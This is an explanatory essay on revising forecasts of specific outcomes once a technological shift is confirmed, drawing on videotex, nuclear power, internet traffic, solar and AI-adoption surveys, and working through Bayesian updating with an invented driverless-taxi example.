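# Revising forecasts of specific outcomes after a technological shift is confirmed

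## What a confirmed shift settles and what it leaves open

Much of technology forecasting is about whether a large change is coming. Once the evidence has settled that, a forecaster still has to predict what the change will lead to, including prices, the number of users, the effect on jobs, and when each outcome will occur. Someone who saw the change coming may also be a good guide to its consequences, but that needs separate evidence, because a forecaster can be right about the change and wrong about what follows. An American study from 1982 correctly predicted a good deal about electronic information in the home but assumed it would arrive on a platform that almost disappeared.

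### Teletext and videotex

In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a private research organisation in California, released *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, a study for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to a television set, while videotex ran both ways, over a telephone line or a cable, so that a household could also send messages and place orders. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reports that the researchers also used "videotex" more loosely, for any system that brings electronic information into the home.

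They expected such services to be fairly common by 1998 and people to use them for messages, shopping and looking things up. When the Pew Research Center reviewed the predictions some thirty years later, many of them held up well: more work done from home, news tailored to each reader's interests, home banking that makes branches matter less, music on demand, and household data going to whoever ran the service. Others did not hold up, since Americans do not settle routine problems by electronic referendum and the two-party system survived.

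The platform itself did badly, though not everywhere. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched the videotex service Viewtron in October 1983 and closed it two and a half years later with just over 20,000 subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). The paper also reported, in *Telephone Systems Pick Up on Electronic Information Where Media Firms Left Off*, that analysts put Knight-Ridder's loss at $50 million and its rival Times Mirror's at $15 million, and that consumers had balked at paying for either the information or the equipment. By contrast, France had given away more than two million Minitel terminals, and CompuServe, which sold plain text to people who already owned a computer, had over 250,000 subscribers.

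Whether the 1982 forecast was right depends on what "videotex" means. A wire story that a reader reposted in the HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list, gives the headline estimate as 40% of US households with two-way videotex by the end of the century. (Walton has close to 40% able to use *teletext* by the early 1990s. The researchers may have made both estimates, or one of the journalists may have mixed them up.) If "videotex" means the terminals and services then on sale, the estimate failed almost completely. If it means any two-way information service in the home, the comparable figure is household internet access, which was 41.5% in August 2000 according to the NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (2000), a US Commerce Department survey report. That is very close to the estimate, but the match is partly luck in the choice of date, since the same survey series had 26.2%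 in December 1998.

The study was right about the shift, wrong about the form it would take, and right about some of the consequences. The same mailing list carried a reply from a sceptic, Lauren Weinstein, who pointed out that most trials of these services had been free to users and expected enthusiasm to fade once companies charged. Weinstein was right about the form. But judging the two forecasts only by whether videotex caught on would give Weinstein all the credit and the Institute none, and would overlook the two-fifths of American households that had gone online.

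The timing of a forecast also deserves a separate grade. Poynter (2003) cites a forecast by the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. Online retail spending in the US did reach $70 billion, but not until almost twenty years after Viewtron's launch.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false. A *technological shift* is a lasting change in what a technology can do or how widely people use it, after which earlier trends no longer hold. The technical literature calls this a regime change or a structural break. A shift is *confirmed* when there is no longer serious doubt that it has occurred, under a stated definition. An *outcome* is a specific, checkable consequence of the shift, such as a price, an adoption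 rate, a date or an employment level.

Write S for the shift and X for the outcome. The *conditional forecast* P(X|S) is the probability of the outcome on the assumption that the shift occurs. The *unconditional forecast* P(X) averages over all the possibilities, including the possibility that the shift never comes. The law of total probability connects them:

P(X) = P(X|S)P(S) + P(X|not S)P(not S)

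Suppose that in 1982 a forecaster takes S to be "at least 40% of US households have a two-way information service by the end of 2000" and X to be "at least a fifth of households bank from home by the end of 2005". The forecaster gives S a probability of 0.6, gives X a probability of 0.3 if S happens, and 0.05 if it does not. (The numbers are invented.) Then

P(X) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

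When S comes true, P(S) becomes 1 and P(not S) becomes 0, so the second term vanishes and the forecast for X rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The new forecast is the estimate of X given S that the forecaster wrote down in 1982. Confirming S doesn't make that estimate any more accurate, though a forecast that rises by half may feel like learning something about home banking.

A second forecaster agrees with the first about everything except the conditional forecast, which is 0.7 instead of 0.3. Before the shift is confirmed, the first gives X a probability of 0.20 and the second gives it 0.44. Afterwards, they give it 0.30 and 0.70. Both were equally right about S, but their disagreement about X has grown from 24 percentage points to 40, because confirmation ruled out the case where S doesn't happen, on which they agreed.

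News of a shift usually comes with details about how it happened. By 2000 a forecaster knew that the service had come through personal computers rather than television terminals, which may well be relevant to forecasts about banking. In that case the added detail, rather than the confirmation itself, justifies changing P(X|S), and the forecaster should be able to say what that detail is.

### Capability, adoption and wider effects

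"The shift has happened" is also ambiguous. It may mean that someone has demonstrated a capability, that people or firms are using the technology, or that its use has had wider effects on output, prices, jobs or politics. The standard definition of technology forecasting, as given in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), covers invention, performance and the rate of diffusion. It excludes wider effects, although the same volume says that the unintended ones often matter more than the obvious ones.

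Times Mirror ran its Gateway videotex service commercially for a year and a half, which showed that households could read the news and bank on a screen, but the service didn't attract enough customers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*, the president of the Times Mirror subsidiary called the consumer reaction "gratifying" but insufficient to support a business. The free trials had been easy to mistake for proof of demand, but they showed only that the system worked and that people would accept it for free.

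Artificial intelligence supplies the best current measurements of these gaps. Tests of a model do not tell us whether products built on it are useful, as Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology*, and the distance from there to the economy is longer still. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) the point takes one line: "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". (Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect.)

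Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the effect of AI coding tools shrank between writing software and releasing it. According to MIT Sloan's summary, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A correct forecast of coding activity would therefore have been badly wrong if applied to downloads. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other, so code that is written faster still has to wait for those steps.

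The gap is wider across whole economies. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. On average 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. The executives answered in the winter of 2025–26 about a period when models were weaker, so their answers don't prove that the effects will stay small. They do show that adoption can be beyond doubt while its effects are hard to find.

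Forecasters can draw only limited conclusions when a technology is widely used but has little visible effect. We would see this pattern if organisations were slow to absorb the technology, but also early in a "productivity J-curve", where firms must first invest in new processes and skills and the gains show up only later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the current figures as compatible with both explanations.

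Confusing the levels can produce large errors because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a capability is certain, wide adoption has a probability of 0.6, and a measurable effect on employment has a probability of 0.5 given adoption, the chance of both adoption and the effect is 0.3. A forecaster who has just watched an impressive demonstration may treat the later steps as almost certain too, and estimate 0.8 without noticing that they skipped any steps.

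### Recording what is confirmed

The remedy is to write down what was confirmed, with a definition, a threshold, a date and a source. Omitting any of these causes trouble, and omitting the definition causes the most. Castellacci (2026) complains in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers describe firms as adopting, using, investing in or innovating with AI, often interchangeably, and rarely state which of these their data measure.

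A change to a US Census Bureau survey in November 2025 showed how much this matters. The Bureau had been asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function instead, the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). (Castellacci compares 7% with 17%, but the 7% appears to be from early 2025, so part of that gap is real growth.) Several early papers had taken the low numbers as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, which is the opposite of the error described above but has the same cause.

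Other surveys differ by much more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares several of them.

| What the survey counts | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | late 2025 | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| US firms using AI in any business function | end of 2025 | about 18% | Allen |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
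| US workers using it at work every day | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| US labour force employed at firms that use AI | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

All of these figures are valid. Large firms use AI more, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but hold about 27% of the jobs. The share of firms that use AI is therefore lower than the share of people who work at firms that use it. The claim that "most of America has adopted AI" is true only by the measure in the last row.

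A usable record might define an AI user as a US business that reports using AI in any business function during the past two weeks. The threshold would be at least 15% of businesses in every reading for four months, starting in mid-December 2025. The source would be the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with the question as worded since November 2025. On those terms the shift is confirmed, since the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The record contains nothing about productivity or jobs, so nobody can later claim that it covered them.

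A vague record is also hard to repair afterwards by converting one measure into another. The St. Louis Fed economists used the ratio between results from narrow and broad questions in European surveys to estimate the result of asking a broad question in the US. Their estimate was 34%, twice the figure the Census Bureau then got with its new question.

### Listing what remains open

Once the forecaster has established what is confirmed, they can list the outcomes that are still possible. The structured analogies method, an established procedure that the National Research Council describes, starts this way. An administrator defines the target situation with advice from unbiased experts, or from experts with opposing biases, and, where feasible, lists its possible outcomes before anyone looks for precedents.

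The outcomes in a list should be mutually exclusive, so that exactly one of them comes true and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, the 1982 researchers might have asked separately which channel the largest number of US households would use to get electronic information at the end of 2000. The candidates were broadcast teletext, a videotex terminal on the telephone line, two-way cable, and a personal computer dialling into a service. Cable was a serious candidate because the Institute expected two-way cable to grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, as the Library Systems Newsletter reported in *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982).

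The list also needs a "something else" entry. In 1982 the internet's ancestor, ARPANET, had fewer than 300 host computers, and a forecaster listing candidates by brand name would probably have left it out, so the winner would have fallen under "something else". Listing candidates by kind works better here, because "a personal computer on a telephone line" covers most of what people had in 2000, when only about a tenth of online households had a high-speed connection. Either way, "something else" must have a probability above zero. Under the ordinary rules of probability, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, and some proper scoring rules (scoring methods that reward forecasters for stating their true beliefs) give an unlimited penalty when an outcome assigned zero probability happens.

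A list of possible outcomes can omit changes in how the outcome is measured, as well as events in the world. Suppose a forecaster had asked in September 2025 whether the Census Bureau's figure for AI use would pass 15% by the end of the year. The figure did pass 15%, mainly because the Bureau had changed the question. A better list for December 2027, for example, would divide the range into under 20%, 20% to under 30%, 30% to under 40%, and 40% or more, and would include a separate outcome in case the Bureau rewords the question again or drops it.

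Outcomes that can occur together, such as higher productivity and lower employment, belong in separate lists. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years and cut jobs by 0.7%. American employees, asked the same question, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. So even people who can see that the technology is in use disagree about whether it will raise or lower employment.

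The claim that AI cut employment by 0.7% is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same firms without AI. A forecaster could instead predict what executives will report when the same surveys are repeated in 2028, or forecast total employment in a named industry and accept that AI will be only one of the factors affecting it. Because the executives answered only for existing firms, jobs at firms founded after the original surveys need a separate forecast.

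## Calculating the revised probabilities

The details reported with the news of a shift can change a forecast as much as the confirmation does. A single worked example shows the two effects separately.

Suppose a forecaster is studying driverless taxis in some country. The shift S is that driverless cars make at least a tenth of the country's taxi trips in 2030. The outcome is whether a developer of driving software (A), a ride-hailing app (B) or a carmaker (C) carries the most taxi passengers in 2033. The forecaster gives S a probability of 0.3 and assigns the other probabilities below. The numbers are invented, and real ones would come mostly from the record of earlier transitions.

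| Outcome | Probability if S happens | Probability if it doesn't | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: software developer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.185 |
| B: ride-hailing app | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| C: carmaker | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

The last column follows from the law of total probability. For A it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.185. (The forecaster has forgotten the "something else" entry, which will cause trouble later.)

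### Bare confirmation

In 2031 the transport ministry publishes its figures for 2030, which show that S is true. If the forecaster learns nothing else, the new forecasts are those in the first column of numbers. A rises from 0.185 to 0.5, C roughly doubles to 0.2, and B falls from 0.72 to 0.3. Learning that S is true is enough to make the developers the favourite instead of the apps.

This kind of revision is called conditioning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives two conditions for it to be correct: the forecaster must now fully believe S, and the relevance of S to everything else must be the same as before. The second condition is called *rigidity*. In the example, it means that P(A|S) is still 0.5 after the news, and that P(B|S) and P(C|S) are also unchanged.

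A forecaster can keep P(A|S) fixed if the news changes the probability of A only by changing the probability of S. To check this, the forecaster can imagine having already been certain of S. If the news would still have changed the odds between A and B, the conditional probabilities need revising too.

### Evidence that also favours an outcome

Most real announcements would fail this test. Suppose the ministry also publishes figures for one of the country's ten largest cities, chosen at random, and a software developer carries the most passengers there. The forecaster expects developers to lead already in about eight of the ten cities if they are going to win nationally (A), about four if the apps are going to win (B), and about two if the carmakers are (C). The chance of seeing this result, known as its *likelihood*, is therefore 0.8 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.2 under C.

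To revise the forecast, multiply each probability by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

| Outcome | Probability given S | Likelihood | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.56 | 1 (after rounding) |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would have given the same answer. This helps because it's much easier to judge that a result is twice as likely under A as under B than to judge how likely it is under either.

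Bare confirmation is the special case in which the likelihoods are all equal. Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that conditioning on a bare fact gives the right answer only if the forecaster was equally likely to receive that news under every possibility compatible with it, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". They show that this is guaranteed only when the possible pieces of news don't overlap, meaning that each possibility is compatible with only one of them.

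A scheduled statistic with a threshold fixed in advance meets the requirement, as long as the forecaster considers only whether the figure reached the threshold. "At least a tenth" and "less than a tenth" can't both be true, and the ministry will publish whichever is true. A journalist who picks one of several true things to report gives no such guarantee.

### How the news was selected

The result changes if the ministry let the developers' trade association choose the city. Developers lead in two cities out of ten even if the carmakers are going to win, so the association could always have found a city where developers lead. The likelihood of seeing such a city is therefore 1 under all three outcomes, and the probability of A stays at 0.5. The figures and the city are the same as before, but they don't help the forecaster distinguish between A, B and C.

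If the forecaster can't tell how the ministry chose the city and thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the likelihoods average 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the revised probability of A is 0.58.

The statistician Glenn Shafer made the general argument in a 1985 article, *Conditional Probability*, using a card puzzle. *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) retells it. A deck has four cards, the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades. A player receives two of them, so the chance that both are aces is 1/6. If the dealer asks "do you have an ace?" and the player says yes, the chance rises to 1/5. If the dealer instead asks about the ace of hearts and the player says yes, it rises to 1/3.

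But suppose the dealer asks only whether the player has an ace, and the player says yes and adds that it is the ace of hearts. The chance of two aces now depends on how the player decides which ace to name. If the player would mention the ace of hearts whenever they held it, the chance is 1/3. If a player with both aces would name one at random, the chance is 1/5, and the dealer learns nothing about the other card from hearing the suit.

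Shafer concluded that conditioning needs a *protocol*, a set of rules, fixed beforehand, for what one might learn and when. Bayesians usually reply that one should condition on everything one has learnt, including the fact of having learnt it. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, answers that this already assumes a protocol, and that people often can't supply one when they have to spell it out. It's hard to disagree, since nobody in 2028 could list everything a ministry's press office might release in 2031 and give each possibility a probability.

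An earlier piece, Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, is more lenient. It allows that a Bayesian argument can still persuade without a protocol if the choice of information isn't systematically biased. Forecasters can usually work to that standard by finding out who released a figure and asking what the same people would have released if A had been a losing bet. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) goes further and proposes rules for revising probabilities when the selection process is unknown. A cruder precaution is to calculate the probability under both assumptions, which here gives 0.5 and 0.71, and see whether the difference matters for the decision.

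### Partial confirmation

Confirmation may also come gradually. Suppose that a newspaper gets hold of a draft of the ministry's figures before publication, and the forecaster raises the probability of S from 0.3 to 0.8. Conditioning doesn't apply, because S is still uncertain. *Jeffrey's rule* covers this case by keeping the conditional probabilities and changing only the weights:

new P(A) = P(A|S) × new P(S) + P(A|not S) × new P(not S)

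= 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41

The same sum gives 0.42 for B and 0.17 for C. The apps are still slightly ahead, even though the forecaster is fairly confident of a shift that would make the developers favourites. The developers overtake the apps only when the probability of S passes about 0.81. Two people who put S at 0.75 and 0.85 would therefore predict different winners even if they agreed on every conditional forecast.

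Jeffrey's rule requires rigidity, meaning that both P(A|S) and P(A|not S) must stay the same. If the leaked draft also contains the figures for the randomly chosen city, P(A|S) is no longer 0.5. The forecaster should first revise it to 0.71, as before, and then apply the weights. Assuming that the city's figures don't change P(A|not S), the revised P(A) is 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58, well above the 0.41 that the rule gives with the old conditional probabilities.

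In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show that, unless rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule violates the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible. Selection also causes problems for Jeffrey's rule, and the condition that Grünwald and Halpern derive for it is even more demanding than the one for ordinary conditioning.

Other news changes P(A|S) but not P(S). For example, an analyst might publish good reasons to think that developers will win *if* driverless taxis catch on, without addressing whether the taxis will catch on. If this raises P(A|S) to 0.75 before the shift is confirmed, P(S) stays at 0.3 and the unconditional forecast for A rises from 0.185 to 0.26.

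A popular automatic method, minimum relative entropy, gets a similar case wrong. It picks the probabilities closest to the old ones that still fit the new information. In a puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, a soldier is equally likely to be in Red or Blue territory and hears over the radio that, if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it. The method raises the probability of Blue above one half, though the message gives her no apparent reason to think Blue is more likely.

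### An outcome nobody had listed

With the shift confirmed, the forecaster's probabilities for outcomes A, B and C in the randomly chosen city are 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The forecaster now realises that city governments might buy driverless cars and run them as a public service (outcome D). Conditioning cannot assign D a probability, because it only redistributes probability among outcomes the forecaster had already considered.

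*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the new outcome should take its probability from the old outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so that the ratios among them stay the same. If D gets 0.15, the other three share the remaining 0.85 as about 0.61, 0.18 and 0.06. The name fits because the method reverses ordinary conditioning, which would restore 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07 if the forecaster later ruled out D.

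Karni and Vierø consider two bets that pay different amounts under A, B and C but the same amount under D. They assume that finding out about D doesn't change which bet a person prefers, since D gives no reason to favor either. Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, this assumption implies that the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C stay the same.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new outcome, so it doesn't determine the 0.15 given to D. They point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. That's a fair defence, but the forecaster still has to judge D's probability, and that judgement greatly affects the other probabilities. If D were given 0.4 instead, A would fall to 0.43.

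Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a discovery can itself affect the old ratios. In one example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely *relative to* their just being warm friends, a possibility you already knew about. You have rationally changed the ratio between two old possibilities.

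The same can happen with taxis. A forecaster who considers cities as operators may remember that cities also license all the other operators, and might well be hard on developers that run their own fleets. If that halves A relative to B and C, the ratio goes from 10:3:1 to 5:3:1. With D at 0.15, A, B and C are then 0.47, 0.28 and 0.09. Making room for D lowered A from 0.71 to 0.61, and the change in the ratio lowers it by a further 0.14.

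A defender of Karni and Vierø can reply that becoming aware of D did not change the ratios, and that they changed only when the forecaster then learnt something about licensing. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply as artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the extra learning.

That seems right when the new possibility comes from thinking alone. But forecasters often learn about unlisted outcomes from the news. If a city announces that it has bought 2,000 driverless cars, the announcement alerts the forecaster to D and is also evidence about A, B and C. A natural way to handle this is to reduce A, B and C proportionally to make room for D, then apply the likelihoods. This method is also useful when the possibility comes from thinking alone, because anyone who wants to change the ratios has to write down why.

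Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should hold when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison, so the disagreement is fairly narrow in practice. Later work has mostly loosened the original rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended it to discoveries that rule out an old possibility. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can say how to extend beliefs to the new list. Schipper (2025) allows people to drop their starting probabilities altogether when they become aware of something new. That might suit a forecaster who decides that the original list was a poor one because it left out city governments.

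A "something else" entry would have avoided some of this. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign some probability in advance to discovering things they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make good sense of a possibility whose content they can't specify. This worry is less serious for a forecasting question, because forecasters can check whether the outcome was "none of the three listed kinds of organisation".

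The likelihoods are harder to set. Suppose "something else" had a probability of 0.15 from the start, with the other three scaled down to match. The forecaster then has to guess how likely the city result was under an outcome that nobody had described. If they guess 0.2, A's revised probability is 0.67, and if they guess 0.8, it is 0.57. There is no good way to choose between those guesses, so the forecaster should report a range.

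### Errors in practice

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster reads the ministry's announcement and raises P(A|S) to 0.71 because of the city result. A week later, the forecaster does the full calculation starting from 0.71, which counts the city result again and raises the probability to 0.85. As Shafer points out, Bayesians decide for themselves which evidence goes into the starting probabilities. The best protection is to date every conditional forecast and note what evidence went into it.

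However, a forecaster can use one announcement both to confirm S and to compare A with B, using the trip total for the first and the city's figures for the second, so that each enters the calculation only once.

Double counting also happens with partial confirmation. Say that a second newspaper runs the story about the leaked draft. If the forecaster treats it as fresh evidence, as strong as the first article, the probability of S goes from 0.8 to 0.97 and A from 0.41 to 0.49. But both papers have the same draft. (Whether a forecaster revises too much in general is a separate matter, which takes a long run of forecasts to test.)

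Another mistake is to start from the unconditional forecast published before S was confirmed, which was 0.185 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.095 for C. Applying the likelihoods to those numbers gives 0.33 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.04 for C. The apps remain clear favourites, at three times their correct probability of 0.21. This happens because the unconditional forecast includes a weight of 0.7 on the possibility that S wouldn't happen, and applying the likelihoods for the city result doesn't remove that weight.

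The most tempting mistake is to treat having foreseen S as evidence for one's view of what follows. Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall fast or slowly, and that S has a probability of 0.5 if they fall fast and 0.1 if they fall slowly. Suppose also that, whatever happens to costs, passengers are equally likely to follow the best software or stay with the apps they know. Given S, A has a probability of 0.8 if passengers follow the software and 0.2 if they stay with the apps. These figures reproduce the original probabilities of 0.3 for S and 0.5 for A given S.

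When S is confirmed, the probability that costs are falling fast rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The probabilities for the question about passengers do not change, and the probability of A is 0.5.

Suppose an optimist predicted that costs would fall fast and passengers would follow the software, while a sceptic predicted the opposite on both. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand and treats each person's views as a package will now favour the optimist by five to one and put the probability of A at 0.70. That would be correct if the two developments were linked, for example if the same advances in software both cut costs and won over passengers. If the optimist just happened to hold both beliefs, no evidence supports the extra 0.20.

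## What past transitions show about which outcomes can be foreseen

The taxi forecaster assigned software developers a probability of 0.5 if driverless taxis caught on. The rules of probability don't determine that number, so forecasters usually take it from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their results give a starting probability.

### Choosing the cases

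The reference class for what follows a shift is smaller than the one for whether a shift will come. In an invented example, 100 new technologies go on sale, 20 of them reach a tenth of their market, and 8 of those go on to reach half. A technology that has just gone on sale has an 8% chance of reaching half its market, but one that has already reached a tenth has a 40% chance, because the 80 that never got that far no longer count. A forecaster who has watched many technologies fail can easily keep using the 8% figure for a technology that has already reached a tenth of its market.

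The opposite mistake is to choose cases by how they ended. In a class of "technologies that transformed their industry", the chance of transforming the industry is 100% by definition. The criterion for inclusion must be something people could observe at the time, such as the technology reaching a tenth of the market. It should also match the stage the present technology has reached, since a technology with many orders may not end up with many users.

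When the outcome is a quantity, the ratio of the forecast to the result is the most useful figure to collect. A ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the result, whether the units are gigawatts or bytes. In the three cases below, the shift was already clear when the forecasters made their predictions.

### Nuclear power

The magazine Resources reported that reactors made up more than half of the steam-driven generating capacity that American utilities planned in 1966, and probably at least as much in 1967. As orders for reactors came in, the Atomic Energy Commission kept raising its forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980. Its 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts (GW), which it raised to 60–90 GW in 1964, 80–110 GW in 1966 and 120–170 GW in May 1967.

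The country had about 52 GW in 1980. The 1962 forecast, made before the boom, was about a quarter too low, while the Commission's "most likely" figure in 1967, 150 GW, was almost three times the actual capacity. The Commission was right that a shift had begun and that its forecast should rise, but it raised the forecast so far that the new one was much less accurate than the old one.

The forecasts for 2000 were even less accurate. Actual capacity was 97.5 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The 1972 figure below is from Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, and the next two are from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The 1976 figure is from Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, and the last is from the congressional auditors at the GAO.

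| Date of forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 | Ratio to the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 825–1,500 GW | 8.5–15 |
| 1974 (lowest case) | 850 GW | 8.7 |
| 1975 (update of the lowest case) | 625 GW | 6.4 |
| 1976 | 700 GW | 7.2 |
| 1979 (ignoring the Three Mile Island accident) | 340 GW | 3.5 |

A common explanation is that energy demand grew much more slowly than expected. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that several models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated total US energy use in 2000 because they left out the later oil shocks and the efficiency gains that followed. For electricity, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969) assumed growth of 6.3% a year in its base case and 4.8% in its lowest case, but the actual rate from 1970 to 2000 was about 3%.

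Demand explains only part of the error, though. Lane expected nuclear plants to make up half of all generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of 1,400 GW. The real total was about 810 GW, and the nuclear share was 12%. The forecast was therefore 1.7 times too high on the total and about four times too high on the share. (The two errors aren't independent. When demand grows slowly, utilities build few plants of any kind, and the old coal plants keep their share.)

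Much of the error in the share came from costs, and there were warnings about those in 1967. The plants then running averaged about 175 megawatts and the newest planned ones nearly 900, so utilities were relying on cost estimates for plants far larger than most of the existing ones. *Resources* reported that General Electric had stopped selling complete plants at a fixed price after site and construction costs rose sharply. In 1966, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had found nuclear power clearly cheaper than coal. A year later, its estimate of nuclear costs had risen 15%, and it called the comparison "about a standoff".

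US orders for new reactors stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which many people blame for the halt. The last order came in 1978, and by 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973, as Gielecki and Hewlett note. Their explanation also includes rising operating costs, complex regulation, unsolved waste disposal and local opposition. The French government was determined to build reactors, but its planners still forecast too much growth. According to the French association Global Chance, an official report of 1973 forecast electricity demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, about 75% above the real figure. Later official reports forecast 158 GW of nuclear capacity in France by 2000, when it actually had about 63 GW.

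By 1979 a forecaster could have done much better by counting plants. The GAO estimated that capacity would reach at most 64 GW if the government licensed only plants that were more than 75% complete, and at most 152 GW if it let every plant with a construction permit go ahead but issued no new permits. Actual capacity fell between those two figures. The GAO meant these as restrictive scenarios, but they were a better basis for forecasting because they started from a list of real building sites.

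Later forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Nuclear Engineering International reports that even in 1999, the US government underestimated how much nuclear power the world would produce in 2000, mostly because it underestimated American output. Operators had learnt to run their reactors for more of the year, and US plants produced 754 terawatt-hours in 2000, up from 610 in 1993, with slightly less capacity. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that nobody would build new reactors and still have been wrong about how much nuclear electricity Americans would use.

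### Internet traffic

In 1998 the US Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated a claim, already common in the telecoms industry, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth by a factor of 12.5 each year. At AT&T Labs, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) collected what evidence they could about real networks for *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow by a factor of about 2,000 at the claimed rate and about 8 at the measured rate, so a company that planned its network around the claim would have built about 250 times the capacity it needed.

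The claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public, but people kept repeating it after traffic growth had slowed. In a later paper, *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko connected the claim to the telecoms crash of 2000, which came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic.

Everyone who repeated the claim was right that the internet was taking off, and even traffic that doubles every year is remarkable. But they were wrong about how fast traffic was growing at the time. They could have corrected this without forecasting skill if they had a recent measurement, which was hard to get because the large network operators published very little.

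### Solar power

Solar forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In 2009 the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, according to The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024). *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, puts capacity in 2024 at 1,852 GW, which is 7.6 times the IEA's projection for 2030.

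The IEA repeated the error in its annual outlooks for most of the following decade. The Economist puts the typical gap at 235%, meaning that actual installations were more than three times what the agency had projected five years earlier. The agency's main scenario kept showing annual installations levelling off near their current rate, but they continued to grow as panels got cheaper. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, came much closer with its projection of 921 GW by 2030, made in the same year as the IEA's 244 GW, but it was still too low.

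The IEA calls its outlooks scenarios, and its main one assumed that governments would keep roughly to their existing policies. Governments changed their policies, so part of the gap between projected and actual growth arose because that assumption didn't hold, rather than because the IEA misjudged growth under existing policies. But policy changes don't explain the whole gap, because each new outlook included the policies that had made the previous one obsolete and still projected that growth would level off.

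The three cases don't support a general rule that forecasters should be bolder or more cautious after a shift. The nuclear and internet forecasters expected booms to continue that were about to end or had already ended, while the IEA expected a boom to stop when it had many years left.

### Fitting a curve to early adoption

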